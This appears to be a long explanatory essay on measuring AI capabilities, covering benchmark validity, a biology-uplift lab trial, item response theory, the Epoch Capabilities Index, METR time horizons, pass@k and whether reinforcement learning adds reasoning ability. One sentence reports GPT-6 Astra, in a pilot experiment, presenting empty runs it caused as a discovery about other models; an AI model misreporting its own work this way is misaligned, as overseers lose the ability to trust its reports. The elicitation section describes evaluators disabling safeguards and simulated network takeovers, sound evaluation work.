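For every decision, the designer must describe the choice, justify it and support the justification with evidence. The evidence matters most because a plausible justification can still be false. Liu and colleagues mention a test of models' preference for stereotypes, which included the passage "Afghanistan shares a border with Pakistan. Most people there are Muslim." A model that prefers this passage to an altered version may only be getting a fact right.

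Desai and colleagues found a similar problem in BBQ, a popular benchmark of social bias. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, asks which of them is strong, and offers "not answerable" as an option. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. On average, the correlation between models' rankings by BBQ accuracy and their rankings on reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than the correlation with their rankings on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, so a company could report progress on bias when its model had only become better at reasoning.

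Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, and found that a shared answer and scoring format predicted similar model rankings better than a shared subject did. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge formed a particularly distinct group. This suggests that their scores partly measure how well a model's answers suit the judge, though it doesn't show that such judges are lenient.

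### From the benchmark to the laboratory

By 2025, leading models outscored experts on some benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Governments and AI companies worried that the models could help beginners do dangerous work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, everyone worked alone on tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus.

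Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three of the tasks at the core of the work, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, which just missed significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely, but so few people finished that it can't rule out a doubling of the chance of success.

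Conversation records suggest some reasons for the gap. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for another task. The participants also lacked some manual skills, which they had to learn by practice. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial measured what beginners could do with the models' help, which also depends on whether they ask the right questions, recognise bad advice and have steady hands. It therefore doesn't show that the benchmarks were bad tests of the models' knowledge. The mistake was inferring the person's success from the model's score. Models have improved a great deal since that summer, so the result is a poor guide to how much help they give now. Finding that out would take another trial, because a higher benchmark score alone wouldn't show it.

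### What benchmarks can establish

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they have driven progress anyway. One benchmark that drove progress is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. After a neural network easily beat other programs on it in 2012, researchers turned to the methods behind most of today's AI.

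Hardt's defence relies on rankings more than on scores. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new set of ImageNet photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but those that had done better on the old set generally did better on the new one too. The old scores were therefore a misleading measure of how well the models recognised objects, but still a good guide for choosing the best method.

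Rankings of language models are less dependable, because some developers prepare their models for a test more than others do. In 2024, Hardt and two colleagues proposed giving every model the same training on the type of task before comparing them. On two popular benchmarks, newer models had seemed better than older ones trained with the same amount of computing, but this advantage largely disappeared after equal preparation. This is like giving Tom and Marta the same revision course before the exam. It makes the comparison fairer, but the score then reflects both what each model could do before and how well it learns from the training. Equal preparation also doesn't ensure that the benchmark measures what its name suggests. A ranking by BBQ accuracy could be perfectly repeatable and still be mostly a ranking of reasoning.

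Epoch AI is more optimistic. In its *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, one speaker suggests that this is almost a golden age of benchmarking. Benchmarks may answer a smaller share of the questions people have about AI, but models can do so much more that there is more to test. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) lists questions that go beyond whether a system can do a particular task, such as whether AI can do whole jobs, carry out AI research, produce new ideas and learn as it works. The article also warns of "benchmaxxing", in which developers pursue high scores while their models lag in the abilities the tests are meant to measure.

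Epoch AI studies learning by having models play a long board game repeatedly. The models play reasonably well from the start, but as of August 2026 they had shown little or no improvement from one game to the next. Another Epoch AI benchmark uses puzzles from a game that it keeps secret, so developers are unlikely to have trained their models on it. Models have still become better at these puzzles, so practising for the tests is probably not the only reason for their progress on benchmarks.

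## Estimating ability from many test results

A single benchmark may be contaminated or badly marked, but dozens are less likely to be wrong in the same way. Researchers therefore combine many scores to estimate a *latent variable*, a quantity they can't observe directly but infer from the pattern of scores. Psychologists have done this with people for more than a century.

### Spearman's general factor

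In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even in subjects as different as French, mathematics and music. He proposed that a *general factor*, which he called g, affects performance on every mental test, and that each test also depends on something specific to it. A test's *loading* is its correlation with g. If g is the only thing the tests share, then

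correlation between two tests = loading of the first × loading of the second.

Suppose vocabulary, arithmetic and shape puzzles have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Vocabulary should then correlate at 0.72 with arithmetic and 0.63 with shape puzzles, and arithmetic should correlate at 0.56 with shape puzzles. A psychologist sees only these three correlations but can calculate the loadings from them. For example, 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 is 0.81, which is the square of vocabulary's loading. With the loadings, the psychologist can estimate each person's g by giving more weight to the tests that depend on it most.

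Later psychologists added levels between g and individual tests. In John Carroll's scheme, which Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li describe, how well people do on a task such as repeating digits depends partly on g, partly on a narrower family of abilities such as working memory, and partly on the task itself. Researchers now attribute up to nearly half of the variation in IQ scores to g, so two people with the same g can still get very different scores on a particular test.

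### From right answers to an ability

*Item response theory* works with individual questions instead of whole tests. In one common version,

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty))),

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and when they are equal the chance of success is 50 per cent. The number a, called the question's *discrimination*, determines how steeply the chance rises with ability. With a = 1, the formula gives:

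| | Question of difficulty 0 | Question of difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person of ability 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Person of ability 2 | 88% | 50% |

Nobody knows these abilities or difficulties beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that make everyone's answers most probable. If a student gets the easy question right and the hard one wrong, the probability of that result is 0.73 × 0.73, or about 0.53, for ability 1 and 0.88 × 0.50, or 0.44, for ability 2, so ability 1 is the better guess. If the student gets both right, the probabilities are about 0.20 and 0.44, so ability 2 is the better guess. Two questions give only a rough estimate, but a few hundred can give quite a precise one.

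When every question has the same discrimination, the formula becomes the *Rasch model*, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. The estimate then depends only on how many questions someone got right. *Models*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives this as one reason for the model's special status. If Marta solved the easy equations and Tom solved the same number of hard word problems, they would get the same estimate. But Tom's pattern is much less likely under the formula. Someone of ability 1 has a 53 per cent chance of getting only the easy question right, and a 7 per cent chance of getting only the hard one right. Many results like Tom's would suggest that the questions don't all depend on one ability.

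### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models score near zero on the hard ones and later models score near 100 per cent on the easy ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar formula to whole benchmarks in order to put models from different years on one scale:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α × (C − D))),

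where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope, which is lower when the benchmark's tasks vary more in difficulty. They estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the possible combinations, because developers and evaluators rarely run old models on new tests.

The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks they took. Suppose every slope is 1. An old model scores 50 per cent on an easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, which we can set at 0. A newer model scores 88 per cent on the same benchmark, so its capability is 2. It scores 50 per cent on a harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 2. If the latest model has taken only the harder benchmark and scores 73 per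 cent, its capability is 3. We can predict that it would score about 95 per cent on the easy benchmark, and that the old model would score about 12 per cent on the harder one.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other. Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As of June 2026, the index used 41 benchmarks, and a model needed results on at least four of them to be included. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 soon afterwards.

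That month Epoch AI also changed its statistical method so that it could report how sure it is of a ranking. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new method, which gives a 72 per cent probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 per cent probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

Perfect scores are a problem for any formula of this kind, because no finite capability gives an expected score of exactly 100 per cent. An analyst has to replace 100 with a slightly lower number. With a slope of 1, using 99 per cent puts the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while using 99.9 per cent puts it 6.9 units above. Tim H found that this choice affects the new index (*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, 2026). The choice matters more as the leading models get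 perfect scores on more benchmarks.

Equal steps on the index also may not be equal steps in capability. Epoch AI says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of the steps comes from the assumptions of the statistical model, as it does with IQ. The objection seems right, because the scores show which models do better on which benchmarks, but a different curve could stretch parts of the scale and fit the same scores about as well.

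### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports ability in hours. It times skilled people on software tasks and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's *50 per cent time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. METR's original method, published in 2025, resembles item response theory with human time in place of difficulty:

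chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−b × log₂(horizon ÷ human time))),

where log₂ counts doublings and b is a slope fitted to each model. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and b is 0.6. It succeeds on half of the four-hour tasks, 77 per cent of the one-hour tasks and 23 per cent of the sixteen-hour tasks. Someone who needs it to succeed 80 per cent of the time should give it only tasks that take a person less than about 50 minutes. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works, and it may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

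In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The interval was wide because the model could do nearly everything in the task set, so there were too few failures to show where its limit was. METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports new results and warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models have horizons of about a working week, and the frontier horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year.

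The method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the relation from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

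The human times are also uncertain. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded, and estimates the time where nobody did. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons under different assumptions and found that counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could more than double or halve the horizons. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, because an error that affects all the tasks equally moves every model's horizon by the same factor. However, if METR had tended to use stronger people for the longer tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too, and the published data aren't enough to test this. The trend is therefore better supported than any claim that a particular model can do a week's work.

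The index and the time horizon largely agree. Ho and colleagues found that models' estimated capability explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of their time horizons. Some agreement is to be expected, because the models came out over several years and almost any two measures of AI that rise with time will correlate.

### Profiles instead of a single number

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, use the example of a high jumper to explain what is wrong with benchmark percentages. An athlete who has cleared 85 per cent of her jumps might be excellent, or might have attempted only low heights. But if we know that she can clear two metres, we can predict what she will do at any height.

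In 2025, Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced ADeLe, a method for measuring how difficult test questions are. Experts write a scale for each cognitive demand, such as how much a question relies on memory or on understanding other people's beliefs. A language model then rates thousands of existing benchmark questions on every scale. Analysts compare the ratings with a system's right and wrong answers to estimate the level of each demand at which the system starts to fail. In the 2025 work, the ratings correctly predicted about 88 per cent of the time whether GPT-4o would answer an unseen question correctly.

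Prunty and colleagues' study, published in August 2026, used 18 capabilities in four groups: memory, control of attention and behaviour, understanding of objects and space, and social communication. Each capability has a scale from 0, where a question doesn't require it, to 5, a level only a small minority of people would reach. They checked that their method could recover the profiles of simulated systems whose capabilities they knew, and then profiled six AI systems. They also asked 410 employees in six fields how important each capability was for their own work. The AI systems' levels varied more between capabilities than between model families. Different jobs needed much the same core capabilities.

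Prunty and colleagues defend using a language model to rate the questions that test language models, which could seem circular. They argue that the rater only applies scales written by human experts, and that such ratings agree well with the experts' own. This addresses careless rating, but the experts' scales may still not match what is difficult for a machine. Such a mismatch can at least be tested for, because a system's success rate would then not fall steadily as the rated demand rose.

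The comparison with jobs is looser, because employees rated how important each capability was, not how much of it the work required. Suppose a duty depends 40 per cent on planning, 40 per cent on communication and 20 per cent on working memory, and a system scores 4, 4 and 1 on them. Its weighted average is 3.4, but if the duty requires at least level 3 in working memory, the system will fail. Prunty and colleagues recommend using their scores to choose what to try first, not to replace a trial.

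*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides a hundred points equally among ten areas of ability taken from human intelligence research in the tradition of Cattell and Carroll, including knowledge, mathematics, working memory, long-term memory and vision. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

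GPT-5's zero in one area is more informative than its total. When the scores are added, a high score in mathematics can make up for an inability to remember yesterday's conversation, although in many jobs it couldn't. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the ten scores instead, GPT-5's total would have been zero. They also chose to weight the areas equally, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index estimates from the data how informative each benchmark is. Psychologists derived the ten areas from correlations in people's test results, so machines' abilities may divide up differently. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in language models' results, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while David Ilić found only one.

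### A tie on the index and a gap at work

If the Epoch Capabilities Index measures general ability, it should help to predict performance on work that isn't in it. Epoch AI has tested this on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a score is the share of the requirements for a human employee that the output meets. In October the leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both averaged 65 per cent, and their output on every task would still have needed revision or been rejected. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing, which it reported as a discovery about those models.

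Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) describes the next round, in November, in which none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent when graded by hand, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two roughly tie on the index. In October, GPT-6 Astra was almost certainly ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index and level with it on the work tasks. If the two rounds are comparable, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about five points higher than its predecessor on the index but did not improve on Epoch AI's tasks.

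Some of the 17-point gap may be chance, because grading by hand limits the number of tasks. But a gap like this could occur even if the index were exact, since two models with the same overall level can have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports separate scores for the earlier pair of models. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch AI's staff write a lot of code and prove few theorems, so a similar difference between the newer models would help explain the result.

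The benchmarks in the index are also all easy to mark, unlike the work. The models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at open-ended ones that call for judgement. The index therefore seems a good guide to progress over several years and to performance on tasks like those in the benchmarks, but a poor way for an employer to choose between two leading models. Ho and colleagues themselves say that a single number can't capture everything a model can do.

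### What the number stands for

In 1923, Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what the tests test, but only as a starting point until research justified a broader definition. One could similarly say that the Epoch Capabilities Index measures whatever its benchmarks have in common, and claim nothing more. This is safe, but it means that the index measures something slightly different every time Epoch AI changes its list of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, even though the models' answers would be the same.

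Boring's caution would be right if indexes built from different benchmarks disagreed. In people, different sets of tests agree closely. In 2004 Wendy Johnson and colleagues gave the same adults three different sets of mental tests and found that the general factors from the three sets correlated almost perfectly. An equivalent study of AI would divide the benchmarks into two groups with different makers and formats, calculate an index from each, and compare how the two indexes rank models released at about the same time.

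Researchers who follow Spearman hold that g is a real property that causes people's scores, and some philosophers defend a similar realism about abilities in general. The main evidence for such a property in AI is that benchmarks correlate, even when their subjects differ. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) likewise reports strong positive correlations across 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. But Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates these correlations.

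Even a perfect set of correlations would not prove that there is a general ability. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that many small, independent abilities could produce Spearman's pattern with no general factor at all. Imagine that the mind has 1,000 of these abilities, each person is strong in some and weak in others at random, and a test score is the sum of the abilities the test uses. If two tests draw their abilities at random, one using a share p of them and the other a share q, the expected overlap gives

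correlation = 1,000pq ÷ √(1,000p × 1,000q) = √p × √q.

This has the same form as Spearman's formula, with √p and √q in place of the loadings. If vocabulary uses 81 per cent of the abilities, arithmetic 64 per cent and shape puzzles 49 per cent, the correlations are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, as in the earlier example. A g calculated from these scores would be a useful summary of how many strong abilities a person had, but it would not correspond to any single thing in the person.

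Collecting more correlations can't settle whether Spearman or Thomson is right, but experiments might. If training a model on mathematical proofs also made it better at booking flights and reading charts, and raised its score on each test in proportion to the test's loading, that would support Spearman's general cause. Gains only on tasks that use the same methods would support Thomson. Researchers can run such experiments far more easily on models than on people. The few results so far are mixed. In Jiang and Zhai's work on puzzles about relations, one kind of training carried over to new relations and another didn't.

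Training a model with more computing power and data usually improves it at most things, so a developer with a bigger budget can improve many separate abilities at once. This could explain the correlations even if none of the models has a general ability.

Differences between models that the general level doesn't explain are also informative. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single dimension fits most of the data well. The next most important dimension picks out models that are strong at coding but weaker at vision and mathematics, a profile typical of Claude models at the time. Spearman allowed for such specialities, so they don't refute him, but they do show that developers can improve some abilities more than others, which fits naturally with Thomson's account. On current evidence, it seems best to treat the index as a summary of many abilities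 that tend to improve together, and to leave open whether something more unified explains them.

### Measuring generality instead

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would settle the matter by no longer trying to measure intelligence. They observe that models' scores on the ARC puzzles don't match how highly people rate their answers in blind comparisons. In their view, talk of intelligence combines three separate assumptions: that a system should do many things well, that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters, and that some inner property explains success. They keep only the first, which they call *generality* and define as

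generality = expected performance on a task drawn at random from the environment.

This resembles Legg and Hutter's formula without the preference for simple environments, and the result likewise depends on the weights someone chooses. A system that is good at programming will count as very general if half of the tasks are programming, but may not if only a tenth are.

Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average can hide whether a system fails only the hardest tasks or fails easy and hard ones alike. They therefore add a measure of generality, calculated as 1 divided by how widely a system's successes spread across the levels of difficulty. It is meant to favour a system that does everything up to some level and nothing beyond it. But if one system can do every task up to difficulty 1, another can do every task up to difficulty 10, and both fail everything above their limits, the formula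 gives about 3.5 for the first and 0.11 for the second. The less able system is therefore rated as far more general. Measuring how sharply success falls off at the limit would avoid this, and would give the two systems the same generality at different levels of ability.

They also argue that a hidden property adds nothing to the record of successes and failures. That would be true if the record were complete, but it never is. The index estimates four-fifths of a table of scores from the other fifth, which requires assuming that a model's results have something in common. Thomson could accept that assumption as easily as Spearman, so Dhar and colleagues are right that nobody has to believe in a single inner intelligence to evaluate AI. But predicting how a system will do on a new kind of task still requires some estimate of its underlying abilities.

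## Finding out what a system could do under better conditions

A system earns each of its scores under particular conditions and might have done better under others, so even a skilful combination of those scores can understate what it could do. Sometimes ordinary conditions are what matter, but a government that wants to know whether a model could help criminals break into computer networks has to ask what a patient, well-equipped user could get it to do.

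### What a success shows and what a failure shows

A student who honestly solves an equation in an exam can solve it under exam conditions, but failing would show only that they didn't solve it that time. The same applies to AI systems. One genuine success at a task too hard to pass by luck shows that a system can do it under the test conditions, but no number of failures shows that it can't. Evaluators still have to check that a success is genuine, because the model may have memorised the answer, guessed it or benefited from lenient marking.

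Repeated failures can still put an upper limit on a system's likely success rate. Suppose trials are independent and each has the same chance p of success. The chance that 100 trials all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is just under 5 per cent when p is 3 per cent. After 100 failures and no successes, we can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 3 per cent. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because the limit after n straight failures is roughly 3 ÷ n. A thousand straight failures would lower the limit to about 0.3 per cent, but no finite number would lower it to zero.

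The limit applies only to the set-up the evaluator used. A model that failed 100 times with one prompt and no tools might succeed half the time with a better prompt and a place to run code. Repeating the original test another 10,000 times wouldn't reveal this.

With few trials, an evaluator can easily misjudge even the set-up they tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that it estimated a person would need 20 hours to take over. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take it over from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30 per cent, an evaluator who ran one trial would have had a 70 per cent chance of seeing it fail, and one who ran three would have had a 34 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time.

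### Getting a better performance

*Elicitation* is the effort to get a system's best performance. An evaluator usually starts with the prompt, since clear instructions and a few worked examples are easy to add. In Lampinen's 2023 experiment on nested sentences, a few examples were enough for language models to match human performance.

If a model refuses to attempt the task, better wording may not help. Evaluators then switch off its safeguards to find out what it could do. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did this to measure the "maximal capabilities" of the closed American models it compared with the Chinese model Kimi K3.

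Tools and memory often make a larger difference, as with the adapter that kept GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between moves on ARC-AGI-3. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, explain why more attempts can't always replace using a tool more. Suppose a model with a search engine has to find the nationality of a film's director. It needs one search to find out who the director is before it can search for that person's nationality. If it can search only once per attempt, it could make a thousand attempts and still have to guess the nationality.

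Models also perform better with more computing time. AISI tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated cyber-attacks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent. The gains showed no sign of levelling off, and the person running the model needed no particular skill to get them. The result of a test stopped at 10 million tokens therefore depends on the budget as well as the model.

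Models can solve many more problems when they are allowed repeated attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a small model 256 attempts at each of 821 math problems. The share of problems it solved at least once was more than 40 percentage points higher than the share that specially trained versions of it solved on their first attempt.

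Finally, an evaluator can train the model further. In the same work, training raised a model's single-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent. But training changes the weights, so the evaluator can no longer assume that the new score reflects what the original model could already do.

### When repeated attempts become a search

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶). Researchers use *pass@k* for the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

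The 1 per cent has to be the chance on that particular problem. A model that averages 1 per cent over 100 problems might have a 1 per cent chance on each, in which case 256 attempts at each would solve about 92 of them. Or it might always solve one problem and never solve the other 99, and then extra attempts would add nothing.

A model's success is weak evidence of its ability if it is given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even a program picking words at random would eventually produce a correct solution. If ability meant succeeding at least once in unlimited attempts, almost any system would have every ability, just as all universal machines can compute the same things given unlimited time.

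For a long answer, though, 256 random guesses would almost certainly all fail. Suppose the solution is a program of 100 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000. Random choice would produce that program once in 10⁵⁰⁰ attempts, and that probability would have to double about 1,660 times to reach near certainty. A model that writes the program once in 100 attempts is only six or seven doublings short. Repeated attempts make up only that remaining difference, so it would be odd to attribute the success mainly to repetition.

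Short answers are easier to guess. The American competition AIME, which many of these studies use as a benchmark, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 256 times would have about a 23 per cent chance of getting the right answer at least once.

It also matters how the right answer is picked out. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being correct, 256 attempts will typically include two or three correct answers. A programmer can test all 256 programs and keep one that passes, but 256 different diagnoses don't help a patient who can't tell which is right. When a checker chooses the answer, the ability belongs to the model and the checker together.

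There is probably no exact point at which ability becomes search, but most cases can reasonably be judged by how much of the narrowing down the model does and how much it leaves to repetition and checking. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* counts a problem as within a model's capability if the model solves it at least one time in eight, and as beyond it if the rate is below about 2.3 per cent, the upper limit that the rule of three gives after 128 failures. By this standard our 1 per cent problem is beyond the model, although 256 attempts would usually solve it. The thresholds suit a user who can make eight attempts. It seems better to give the success rate along with the number of attempts and the token budget, as AISI does when it reports average success on 70 short cyber tasks with five attempts at each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

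### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Developers train models to reason partly by *reinforcement learning*, or learning from rewards. In the version discussed here, the model writes several solutions to a problem without being shown how to solve it, and a program marks each final answer right or wrong. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make solutions like the successful ones more likely. The model's scores rise, which could mean that it has learned to reason in new ways or that it now does more reliably what it could already do occasionally.

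Yue and colleagues used pass@k to compare open models before and after this training, in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the original *base models* caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Base models could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that their trained versions could. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits which problems the trained model can solve, and that this training only makes good solutions easier to find. Training on solutions written by a stronger model did extend the limit.

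A small example shows how the two curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 30 per cent chance of solving one problem and a 2 per cent chance of solving another, and training changes these to 90 per cent and zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

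Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k counts right answers that base models reach by bad reasoning. They counted an attempt as a success only if the reasoning was also correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and training did not improve results on a third, which included many physics problems.

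There were too many solutions to read, so Wen and colleagues had a small language model judge the reasoning in each one several times, and they checked some of its verdicts by hand. Those verdicts might be biased toward the tidier style of a trained model. Yue and colleagues also read some solutions themselves, and found that their base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of the 25 hardest school arithmetic problems it solved. Guessing doesn't explain their programming results well either, because the code has to pass a set of checks. Wen and colleagues probably have the stronger argument on AIME, where the short answers are easier to guess, but their objection doesn't account for everything that Yue and colleagues found.

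They also prove that rewarding right answers makes correct reasoning more likely, as long as correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. The proof assumes that some attempts already succeed, so it is compatible with the view that training brings out abilities the system already had.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues offered another reply with their 2025 project ProRL, which continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's group found new patterns of reasoning after training but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Liu's group suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the model really began to explore.

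*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes why reinforcement learning has trouble with the hardest problems. The method compares each attempt at a problem with the average of the group of attempts, so if they all fail, the model learns nothing from them. Cai and colleagues therefore showed each model worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond its limit before returning to reinforcement learning, and did this three times. Across five small models, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

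Zhai and colleagues studied models that use a search engine, using 100 questions where one search had to build on another. Within 64 attempts at each question, the base model solved 77 and a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. The trained version solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. If each of these six differences were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22 per cent of the time, so the gain may be chance. There is stronger evidence that the reinforcement-learning version outperformed a third version, which was trained to imitate worked examples of the same practice questions. The third version solved 73, and the split was nine to one in favour of reinforcement learning. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2 per cent of the time.

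Zhai and colleagues say that training expands a model's capability only if the trained model can solve a problem that the base model couldn't solve in any number of attempts. But a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so it could solve any problem with enough attempts. Taken literally, then, the definition means that training can never expand capability. Sixty-four failed attempts at a problem show only that the base model's success rate on it is probably below about 5 per cent.

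The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that the effect depends on how close a problem is to the limit of what the base model can do. Most of these results fit that explanation. All of them come from models far weaker than today's best.

### Revealing an ability or creating one

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* offers an example that makes both sides look right. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of getting each step of a calculation right. It then has a 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent, chance of solving a problem with five independent steps, and it will fail 128 attempts in a row nearly three times out of four. If training raises the chance per step to 70 per cent, the chance of solving the whole problem rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. In the experiment behind this example, models practised only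 single steps in invented systems of algebra and were then tested on problems with two to five steps. Their accuracy on individual steps predicted their accuracy on the longer problems.

The training improved the model's existing ability to do a single step. It is just as natural to say that it created the ability to solve five-step problems, which the model had hardly ever managed before. Whether training added an ability therefore depends on which ability is meant.

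The rule that an ability is what a system can do without further learning is too strict for small adjustments, because it counts anything that requires new weights as only the potential to learn. If training on ten examples teaches a model to put its answer in the right format and its chemistry score then jumps from 5 to 60 per cent, the examples can't have taught it chemistry, although ten thousand solved chemistry problems might have.

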